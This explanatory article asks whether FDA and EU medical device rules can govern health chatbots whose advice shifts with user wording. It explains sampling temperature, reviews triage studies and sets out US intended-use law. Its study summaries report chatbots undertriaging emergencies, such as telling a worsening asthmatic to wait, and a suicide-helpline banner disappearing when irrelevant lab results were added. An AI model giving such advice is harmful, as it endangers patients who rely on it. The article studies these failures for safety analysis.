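# Can medical device regulation govern AI whose behaviour varies with user wording?

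## What does medical device regulation do, and why does user wording matter to it?

Medical device regulation governs which health products a company may sell, what evidence it needs beforehand and what it must do afterwards. These products range from bandages to pacemakers and include software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the system. In the European Union, national authorities and independent assessors apply the main statute, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Both systems begin with the manufacturer's description of what the product is for, and nearly everything that follows depends on it.

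Chatbots built on language models fit this arrangement awkwardly. Users can ask them anything in any words, and two people with the same symptoms can get different advice because they described those symptoms differently. Whether a given chatbot counts as a medical device is a separate legal question, which each of the two jurisdictions decides by its own tests.

### Six steps, each resting on the one before

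Suppose a company sells a program that checks adults' chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue. That description is the program's stated use, which American law calls the intended use and European law calls the intended purpose. The MDR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), bases the intended purpose on what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in its clinical evaluation. The FDA looks for the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. It may infer that intent from their statements, the product's design or the way they distribute it, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency's briefing for its advisers.

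The stated use largely determines the risk class, which sets how much outside review the product needs. A mistake by the queue-sorting program delays a reading that a radiologist will still make. If the company instead said the program could send patients home with no radiologist involved, the same mistake could kill someone, and a regulator would expect a higher class.

The MDR also requires clinical evidence at a level that suits the device's characteristics and intended purpose, and it defines "performance" as a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer states. An assessor therefore asks whether the program finds collapsed lungs in adults, and has no reason to ask whether it is accurate in general or good at finding broken ribs.

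Manufacturers use labelling to tell users the device's stated use and tested limits. Labelling includes the label and the literature that comes with the device. Here, the manufacturer might tell the hospital that the program is for adults only and that a radiologist must still read every image. A manufacturer that had skipped the testing would have no reliable information to include.

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If a change needs review, the manufacturer generally files a new submission, unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already covers it. A PCCP lists certain changes in advance and describes how the manufacturer will assess them. Either way, someone has to compare the altered program with the version the FDA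 originally authorised, using the original evidence as the baseline.

Under the MDR, manufacturers must collect data on a device throughout its life and use them to update the benefit-risk assessment, instructions, labelling and clinical evaluation. The stated use also affects how to interpret those data. If a program is labelled only for adults, a missed collapsed lung in an adult counts against its performance, but a miss in a child means the hospital was using it outside its label, which calls for a different remedy.

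A vague statement of intended use therefore undermines every later step. The FDA has acknowledged that without a well-defined intended use for generative AI, which produces new text or images, it may struggle to assign a risk class or work out which requirements apply. Its example was a tool that summarises a patient's appointment. If the tool adds a diagnosis that nobody raised at the appointment, it is diagnosing, which is a use its manufacturer never stated.

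### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into Classes I, II and III, with controls tightening from Class I to Class III, and its *Overview of Device Regulation* sets out the main routes to market. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Most Class II devices go through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk products that have no predicate. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most stringent submission, which requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

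In the EU, a manufacturer may put a CE mark on a device once the device has passed a conformity assessment. Devices fall into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and manufacturers declare conformity themselves for most Class I products. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part, according to the European Commission's *Medical device classification*. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. It usually audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for some devices, also reviews the technical file, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *Medical devices*.

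American regulators have plenty of experience with AI such as X-ray software. The FDA has authorised roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most through the 510(k) route and most in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to be generative when the Congressional Research Service looked in June 2026, and MedTech Dive reported in September that this was still so. Nobody has yet seen how the six steps would work on an authorised chatbot in the United States.

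### Bounded inputs and open ones

A home glucose meter takes a drop of blood and returns a number. The X-ray program takes one kind of image and either flags it or doesn't. Both can give wrong results, for example because of sugar on the finger or a badly exposed film, but an engineer can list most of the causes in advance and test them. Neither device takes the user's words as input, so a frightened person and a calm one get the same glucose reading from the same drop of blood.

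A chatbot has no such boundary. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that methods it developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Those methods rely on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and the range for generative AI may be too large for this to be practical, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The paper is not binding. The FDA published it to gather comments, and says on its page for the document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper does not change its policy.

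One imaginary person makes the difficulty concrete. It is Friday evening. Someone with asthma has been short of breath for two days, woke twice last night coughing, and now needs a reliever inhaler every three hours where twice a week used to be enough. Assume that a competent clinician, hearing this, would want the person seen tonight. The person could put it to a chatbot in three ways:

- The first message gives the facts plainly and asks what to do.
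- The second gives the same facts and adds that a friend says it is nothing.
- The third gives the same facts but asks only whether to wait until Monday.

The friend's opinion and the mention of Monday don't affect the person's airways. The replies may reasonably differ in length and tone, and a good reply to the second message might address the friend's opinion, but both should advise the same urgency. If they don't, the product shows wording sensitivity, meaning that its advice changes with the phrasing while the clinical facts stay the same. Telling this person that they can wait until Monday is undertriage, which is advice less urgent than the case requires.

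Overtriage is the opposite error. A chatbot that sent everyone with a cough to hospital would get all three messages right, but it would also cause unnecessary care and anxiety and lose its users' trust over time. The FDA raised these harms in the discussion paper, according to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render.

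### How a prompt becomes an answer

Wording can have this effect because of the way a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole of the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The pick is normally a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

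*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the software's answer to the plain message from the person with asthma has so far reached "You should see a doctor". In this invented example, the next token will be either "tonight", with probability 0.7, or "Monday", with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, three in ten people who type exactly the same words are told "Monday". Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the more likely token, so everyone is told "tonight".

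In practice, even a setting of zero leaves a little variation. Computers round their arithmetic, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and that order depends on which other users' prompts the chip is processing at the same moment. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four fairly small models, using general-knowledge questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The team ran each model on a single chip and expected more variation when a model runs across several. For the asthma case, this suggests that rounding matters mainly when "tonight" and "Monday" are about equally likely.

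Rewording a message can change the probabilities themselves, because the model computes them from the text. Suppose the friend's remark shifts them to 0.4 for "tonight" and 0.6 for "Monday". At a temperature of zero, the model now produces "Monday" every time. A tester who ran that message a hundred times would get the same answer each time and might conclude that the model is reliable. Repeating a prompt reveals randomness, but the tester has to vary the words to find sensitivity to wording, and the possible variations are endless. In 2024 the FDA accepted that slightly different phrasing can produce a different response and that nobody can reasonably evaluate every input a model might meet.

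### The model and the product

The person with asthma uses a product built on a foundation model, not the model itself. A foundation model is a general model on which companies build many different products, and its developer usually doesn't intend it as a medical device. EU lawmakers made a similar distinction in the AI Act, writing that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system (quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026).

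Users interact with the deployed product, which may include more than the foundation model. It may have a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the developer gives the model before the user types anything. It may also use retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Guardrails may block, redirect or add to the output, and the interface determines what the user can enter and see.

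Each of these parts can change the advice. One company might write a system prompt that makes the chatbot ask about inhaler use before it answers any question about breathing, and add a guardrail that attaches an urgent-care notice when certain symptoms appear. Another company might use the same foundation model and do neither. The three asthma messages could then get consistent advice from the first product but not the second, so testing the foundation model alone would show little about how either product behaves. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also leaned towards evaluating the final product as users would encounter it.

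The parts can also change separately after sale, and sometimes different companies change them. Hall Render lists updates to the model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails and interface among the changes the FDA has in mind. The firm that sells the medical product often did not build the model inside it and has limited knowledge of how that model works or when it will change.

### What each step has to do for this person

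The test for each step in the chain is whether it keeps the advice at "tonight" for all three messages or, failing that, alerts someone who can correct the error.

The stated use has to cover a person like this one, or the product has to decline the question however it is worded. The risk class has to reflect what happens to someone who waits until Monday when they needed care sooner. Before sale, someone has to test the question about a friend and the question about Monday as well as the plain account, and a warning on the label has to make some difference to a breathless person typing on a phone. When the company switches to a newer model, it has to check whether the answers to all three have changed. Monitoring has to pick up the person who asked on Friday, took the advice, got worse over the weekend and didn't think to report the chatbot.

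## How much does a model's medical advice change with the user's wording?

Several research teams have run experiments using variations much like the three asthma messages. In some, the advice barely changed. In one, a model that had sent every patient to the emergency department sent only one in eight after a remark was added. The results vary so widely partly because the teams changed different things. Two replies about the same illness can differ for five reasons, and only two of these, paraphrase and framing, count as wording sensitivity.

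| What differs between the messages | In the asthma example | Is a change in advice wording sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt runs again | The plain message, sent twice | No, this is randomness |
| Paraphrase | "Short of breath" becomes "can't catch my breath" | Yes |
| Framing or tone | "A friend says it is nothing" | Yes, unless the tone tells a clinician something |
| The facts supplied | The message leaves out the inhaler | No, and the change may be proper |
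| The answer format demanded | "Reply with one letter, A to D" | No, if a tester or developer sets the format |

It is not always clear whether two messages differ only in wording. Someone who writes "really short of breath" may be adding emphasis or reporting a worse symptom, and the best available check is whether clinicians would change their own advice. If a model changes its advice because of a new fact that has no bearing on the danger, that is a mistake, but wording didn't cause it. Format counts as part of the wording when the user sets it, as in "yes or no, can it wait?"

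### The same words twice

A model can change its advice even when the user's wording stays the same, so any measurement of the effect of wording needs a baseline. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the public versions of three chatbots. In July 2026, the researchers sent each chatbot 150 questions about breathing and lung disease twice, about ten days apart, in separate conversations. Respiratory physicians judged that the two replies would lead a patient to do the same thing in 94.0% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. Large jumps in urgency, such as from emergency care to staying at home, occurred in two, five and eight of the 150 pairs, respectively.

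Companies can change a public chatbot's model or instructions without telling anyone, so the team did not attribute every difference to chance. A consistent chatbot is not necessarily safe, since it can give the same bad advice twice.

The number of repeats also matters when comparing studies. Suppose a model's answer is "tonight" 90% of the time and "Monday" otherwise. Two runs will differ 18% of the time, but ten runs will include both answers 65% of the time. *ALLMTS* (2026), which describes an automated triage system built on clinical guidelines, used ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. A comparison model with web search changed its answer at least once in 13 scenarios. The guideline-based system gave the correct urgency on all ten runs in 47 scenarios.

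Fifteen models tested on psychiatric cases gave even more consistent answers. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, sent each message three times in identical form and measured agreement at 0.971, where 1 is perfect. They used a low temperature of 0.2, which favours consistent answers, and connected to the models directly, so the figure excludes any effects of a consumer product.

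### The same facts in new words

The psychiatric study also provides some of the best evidence on how paraphrasing affects fairly recent models. Weilnhammer and colleagues used 112 invented cases, each with a set level of urgency. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the case notes into messages that a patient or relative might send and that included every clinically necessary fact. The team then had GPT-5.4 write new messages from the same notes and retested 13 of the chatbots. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 2.1).

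That is a small effect, but the messages were long, fluent and complete, with a median of 564 words. The team accepts that model-written messages may be less varied than real ones. Average accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. If ten cases in a hundred go from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but twenty people receive different advice.

Less polished rewording caused more errors in Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, which tested models on medical exam questions. Synonyms mostly didn't affect the models' performance, but changing the sentence order often led to wrong answers. In one example, the answer for a smoker with a cough changed from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which was correct, to fluid on the lungs. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models of similar age or older, so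 the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### A friend's opinion and a worried tone

The best-known experiment in this field includes a counterpart to the asthmatic's reassuring friend. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs.

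Each of the resulting 60 vignettes went in 16 times, once for every combination of four changes:

- The patient was Black or white.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- The patient did or did not mention an obstacle to care, such as transport.
- The message did or did not contain an "anchoring" remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

That produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: A (stay at home and keep watch), B (have an appointment in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to an emergency department immediately). Half the vignettes had one right answer, and for the other half, which the team called edge cases, physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

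In the edge cases, the recommended level shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the anchoring remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. In the clear cases, the remark had no significant effect on undertriage. The ten-percentage-point increase in the edge cases is easier to interpret than the published odds ratio of 11.7, which makes the effect sound very large. That ratio comes from a statistical model that allows each vignette its own baseline, while the ratio calculated from the raw counts is about 4.5.

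The remark didn't always lead to delay either. Some remarks were false alarms, and 21 of the 40 shifts overall were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but had too little data to rule one out. The data were compatible with undertriage being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common in Black patients.

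An anchoring remark can reverse a model's advice even in a clear emergency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models on all 16 versions of each of two emergency vignettes, one describing an asthma attack and the other diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for asthma in five of the eight versions without the remark and two of the eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For ketoacidosis, it chose the emergency department in all eight versions without the remark but only one of the eight with it, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because this result comes from one model on one vignette, it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

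The wording of a question about a treatment can also affect a model's answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs of differently worded questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion.

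When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%, so most of the disagreement was present even without a change in framing. The drop was larger, from 78.4% to 70.7%, in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no detectable difference.

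An answer of "uncertain" to one wording and "higher" to the other counted as a disagreement, so a disagreement did not always mean opposite advice. For the baseline, the team repeated only the positive questions. If negative questions produce more erratic answers by themselves, part of the apparent framing effect is extra randomness.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues tested whether doctors are as easily swayed by wording as models are, which none of the experiments above did. They rewrote patients' messages and clinical cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding emphasis ("really", "very") or adding doubt ("I think", "maybe"). Ten physicians and five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral.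 An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of three physicians who had judged the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original versions, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, and about ten points lower on the emphatic versions. The comparison between versions is rough because the team applied tone changes only to the two sets of cases that contained patients' own messages, and the physicians also scored lower on those sets.

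A fairer comparison keeps only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite and compares each case with its own original. Averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy then changed as follows:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

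The physicians' answers in this table are steady partly because the team selected cases on which they had been steady. The models' losses are still informative because the rewrites in these cases did not change the doctors' answers, although Gourabathina and colleagues warn that an unchanged yes or no does not prove that a rewrite was clinically equivalent. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the rewrite added doubt. MedGemma's accuracy fell only slightly, but this isn't reassuring because it started with the lowest score.

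The models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewrites often made this worse. Changes in tone may therefore lead more often to unneeded appointments than to missed care, although some rewrites also led some models not to recommend care that was needed. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The other studies tested newer models with the reassuring friend, the negative question and the new paraphrases, but newer models have not been tested in this comparison with physicians.

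### Missing facts and irrelevant ones

Medical advice should change when the relevant facts do. A negative throat swab, for example, is a good reason to worry less about a sore throat. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and other findings to their vignettes, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from minor illnesses, for which the share of responses recommending too much care fell from 95.3% to 34.4%.

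The same change produced a stranger result in another case, in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only this history, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a suicide helpline in 16 of 16 responses. When it also contained normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of 16, although such results do not make a person with suicidal thoughts safer.

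All 32 responses recommended the same urgency, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The guardrail did change, but a tester who recorded only the urgency would have missed it. The team then tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, including this pair. The guardrail banner appeared for four of them and never for the other ten. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method of suicide than for patients who had.

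Real users create a different problem because they decide which facts to supply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a medical scenario, decided what care was needed on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

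When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and named relevant conditions less often.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer.

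Much of this is therefore a problem of missing facts and poor communication, so the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% does not measure sensitivity to wording. A closer test is a pair of conversations in which two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Because each message received only one reply, it is unclear whether the small differences in wording caused the different advice or whether the chatbot's replies would have varied even with identical wording.

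Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and varied less than people did, and their results only weakly predicted those of real users. The models tested are now at least two generations out of date. Newer ones may ask better questions, but some users will probably still leave out details such as an inhaler.

### One letter or a paragraph

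The most widely reported result from the ChatGPT Health study is that in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), the product told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. They suggest that the product recognised textbook emergencies and failed when the urgency depended on how an illness was progressing.

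Sixty-four responses sound like a reasonable sample, but they came from four vignettes, each used 16 times. Responses to the same vignette tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than a new patient would. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number per vignette, and *r* is how strongly responses to the same vignette resemble one another, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). With *n* = 64, *m* = 16 and an illustrative *r* of 0.5, the effective sample size is 64/8.5, or about 7.5. The product undertriaged the four vignettes 15, 13, 5 and 0 times out of 16. A standard estimate of *r* from those counts is about 0.6, which gives an effective sample size of about six. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points with 64 independent responses,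 but it is about 36 with 7.5, so undertriage could be anywhere from rare to usual in cases like these. The four vignettes also describe only two illnesses, and the asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

The answer format may also have affected the result. The test prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Consumers rarely talk to a chatbot this way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies to find out how much of the result came from these instructions.

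In the first study, five models answered questions about 17 new scenarios, once under exam-style instructions like the original ones and once as ordinary patient messages. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with patient messages. The contrast was sharpest in the asthma scenario, which each model answered 25 times in each format with the same clinical content. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in sentences, all three recommended it all 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

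The second study used the original 60 vignettes, in their plain versions without the added remarks, and six models. The team also had each case rewritten as a patient might put it. A physician rejected eight of the first 60 rewrites because they had altered the urgency or the content, which gives some idea of how hard it is to change the words and nothing else. Each case then ran in four combinations of wording and answer format:

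| Wording of the case | Answer demanded | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Undertriage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text improved the models' performance in the first study but made it slightly worse in the second. The researchers dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation improves performance. They attributed the reversal to different scenarios, to having changed several things at once in the first study, and to the scoring.

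To grade the free-text answers, two other models converted each one into a letter. Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage of an emergency was converted to a C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Yet in the symptom-only cases, where most of these answers fell, the tested models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The scale has no letter for same-day care. About 60% of all the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading, which no single letter can express either.

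Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a real change in the advice from the change in how they scored it. Each format produced a new response, so the difference between 50% and 21% may reflect both. Their results show that the measured rate depends on the format, but not that the failures come from the format rather than the models' abilities. They also had no access to ChatGPT Health and tested other companies' models alongside OpenAI's.

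The reply seriously weakens 51.6% as an estimate of how often a chatbot would fail in an emergency, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. In the original data, the product undertriaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions, compared with 33 of 64 across all versions. With only one response to each plain vignette, the data are too few to show that the added remarks caused the difference.

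One vignette, an asthma case that gave only symptoms, came out badly in every answer format, with the six models mostly choosing a less urgent option than the emergency department. But physicians disagreed about the right answer. Three on the original team classed the patient, who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, as an emergency. The physician who checked answers for the replication disagreed because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

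Other evidence also shows that format matters, but the direction of the effect varies. In the psychiatric study, accuracy was 53.2% when the instructions defined four levels and asked for a letter, and 58.9% when they asked for a one-sentence recommendation. A developer's instructions can matter as much. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a prompt telling the models to reason like a frontline clinician. With that prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, each on a single run. A company that tuned its system prompt on one model could not assume it would work on another.

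### The size of the effect

Paraphrasing a complete and fluent account of an illness has little effect on the average accuracy of models released up to March 2026. Accuracy changed by less than one point in psychiatric triage and by roughly two or three points, in either direction, on the general vignettes. Framing has a larger effect. It added 3 to 8 points of disagreement on questions about treatments, beyond what repetition produced, and shifted ChatGPT Health's borderline triage decisions by 10 points. Changes in tone and gender caused losses of 1 to 14 points where physicians held steady, but this is established only for five older models.

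These figures can't be combined into a general rate, because the tasks and scoring differ and no team used rewordings, repeated runs and a panel of physicians together to test a consumer product. The triage experiments also include no close equivalent of the question about waiting until Monday, in which the user reveals the answer they hope to hear.

The risk also differs between patients. ChatGPT Health never undertriaged the textbook emergencies, whichever remarks the researchers added. Its advice was much less stable for borderline cases and for emergencies marked by gradual worsening. The person with asthma is in the second group. Their case is urgent because they have been getting worse for two days and relief from their inhaler now lasts three hours, not because of any single symptom. A tired person typing on a phone could easily leave out either fact.

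## When is a chatbot a medical device in the United States?

Under American law, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose its company intends for it. Giving dangerous advice, such as telling someone with worsening asthma to wait until Monday, doesn't by itself make a chatbot a device. A lawyer would check the statutory definition and then the exceptions Congress has made for software. Even if the chatbot is a device, the FDA may have decided not to enforce the rules for products of that kind.

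### A definition based on purpose

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or "other similar or related article" that meets one of three conditions. The most relevant condition for chatbots is that the article is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The other two conditions cover articles listed in official compendia of medicines and articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition appears in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's advisers.

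Advice about how soon to see a doctor doesn't fit neatly into that list. "You should be seen tonight" doesn't name a disease or prescribe anything. But giving that advice sensibly requires judging how serious the illness is, and its purpose is to get the illness treated before it gets worse. A company might answer that a first-aid leaflet does the same. The statutory wording is broad enough for either reading, so much depends on what else the company has said and done.

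In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. These include software for running a health care facility, for keeping patient records and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to any disease. It also excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care.

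### How to prove what a company intends

The FDA judges intended use by objective intent, so a company's own account of what it had in mind doesn't decide the matter (21 CFR 801.4; eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). Courts have told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant evidence.

When the FDA last amended the regulation, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency rejected this in the Federal Register (2021), pointing out that Congress had written "intended" and not "claimed". Four Supreme Court justices had made the same point in a tobacco case in 2000, but they were in dissent, and the majority left the question open. Lower courts have mostly sided with the FDA, often against sellers whose labels denied the obvious:

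- A website sold the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs "for research only", and a jury convicted its owner.
- A man allegedly sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert with no label at all. The court said that the missing label might even strengthen the case against him, since buyers already knew what the gas was for.
- A glove manufacturer said it didn't intend its gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer was the United States government, which bought them only for medical use, and the court held that they were devices.

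A disclaimer is evidence of a product's intended use, but other evidence can outweigh it. The product's design can also be evidence. The FDA's examples include a stent (a tube that holds a vessel or duct open) in a size suited to a use other than the one on its label. A name such as "CardioCalm" could also suggest an intended use.

The agency also gave a software example that fits chatbots less well, in which a manufacturer builds a medical function into its program and locks it. The FDA may not review that function until the manufacturer wants to unlock it. A general chatbot's ability to discuss asthma, however, comes with its other abilities and is available to every user unless the company adds a guardrail.

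### Can knowing about medical use be enough?

Companies that run chatbots know that people use them to get medical advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The hardest part of the American test is probably deciding whether such knowledge can create an intended use.

The regulation allows a company's intent to be inferred when people use an article, with the company's knowledge, "for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". Under the 2021 amendment, however, a firm isn't regarded as intending a new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use its device that way. For example, a device sold for knees doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company learns that surgeons also use it on elbows.

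This protection came after a long dispute. In 2015 the FDA proposed deleting the language on knowledge, but in 2017 it issued a final rule that kept it. The 2017 rule "set off a firestorm", according to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), written by lawyers who represent the industry. The agency delayed the rule, proposed a new one in 2020 and finalized it in 2021.

The protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from review, and only their use by health care providers. In a footnote to the 2021 rule, the agency confirmed that its position doesn't apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". A general chatbot has no authorised medical use, and most of the people asking it about their symptoms are not clinicians, so the protection doesn't extend to it. The rule therefore leaves open whether the company's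 knowledge could be enough by itself.

The argument that a company's knowledge of medical use is enough to make its product a device starts with the purpose of the statute. When Congress extended the FDA's powers over devices in 1976, a House committee reported that the government could consider how people use a product in deciding whether it is a device. Courts have since relied on actual use, as they did with the gloves. If knowledge didn't count, a company could serve millions of patients every week and avoid device regulation by printing a one-sentence disclaimer. The FDA has warned about this kind of evasion for years, and it points out that Congress required review before sale so that the agency wouldn't have to wait until people were harmed to act.

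One argument against treating knowledge of medical use as enough is that, under the regulation, such knowledge "may" be evidence, but its weight isn't specified. In the FDA's precedents, it was never the only evidence. The laughing gas had one plausible use in that car park, and the gloves had one customer, whereas people also use a general chatbot to write emails, plan holidays and fix computer code. If knowledge of medical use were enough, the same reasoning would apply to search engines, online encyclopaedias and perhaps public libraries, whose staff know that people borrow books about asthma for medical reasons.

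The FDA has accepted that claims matter more for some products than for others. Its example was honey, which is ordinarily a food but became a drug in one case because the seller called it a panacea. By contrast, a drug such as dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant that one seller distributed for recreational use, affects the body whatever the label says. Chatbots are arguably closer to honey, because text has no direct effect on the body, although following a chatbot's advice may.

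The argument against seems stronger when the company's knowledge is the only evidence. The precedents involve physical goods and sellers who had arranged their business around the use they denied. A company that offers a general tool and learns that some people ask it medical questions has done much less. The argument weakens if the company acts on what it has learned. If it trains the model to judge urgency, adds a health section and advertises it, the FDA would also have evidence from design and promotion, and the company's knowledge would help explain why it did those things.

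### Software for clinicians and software for patients

If a chatbot's purpose does bring it within the definition, the company might still look to the exception for CDS. Software must meet all four of these criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
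- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

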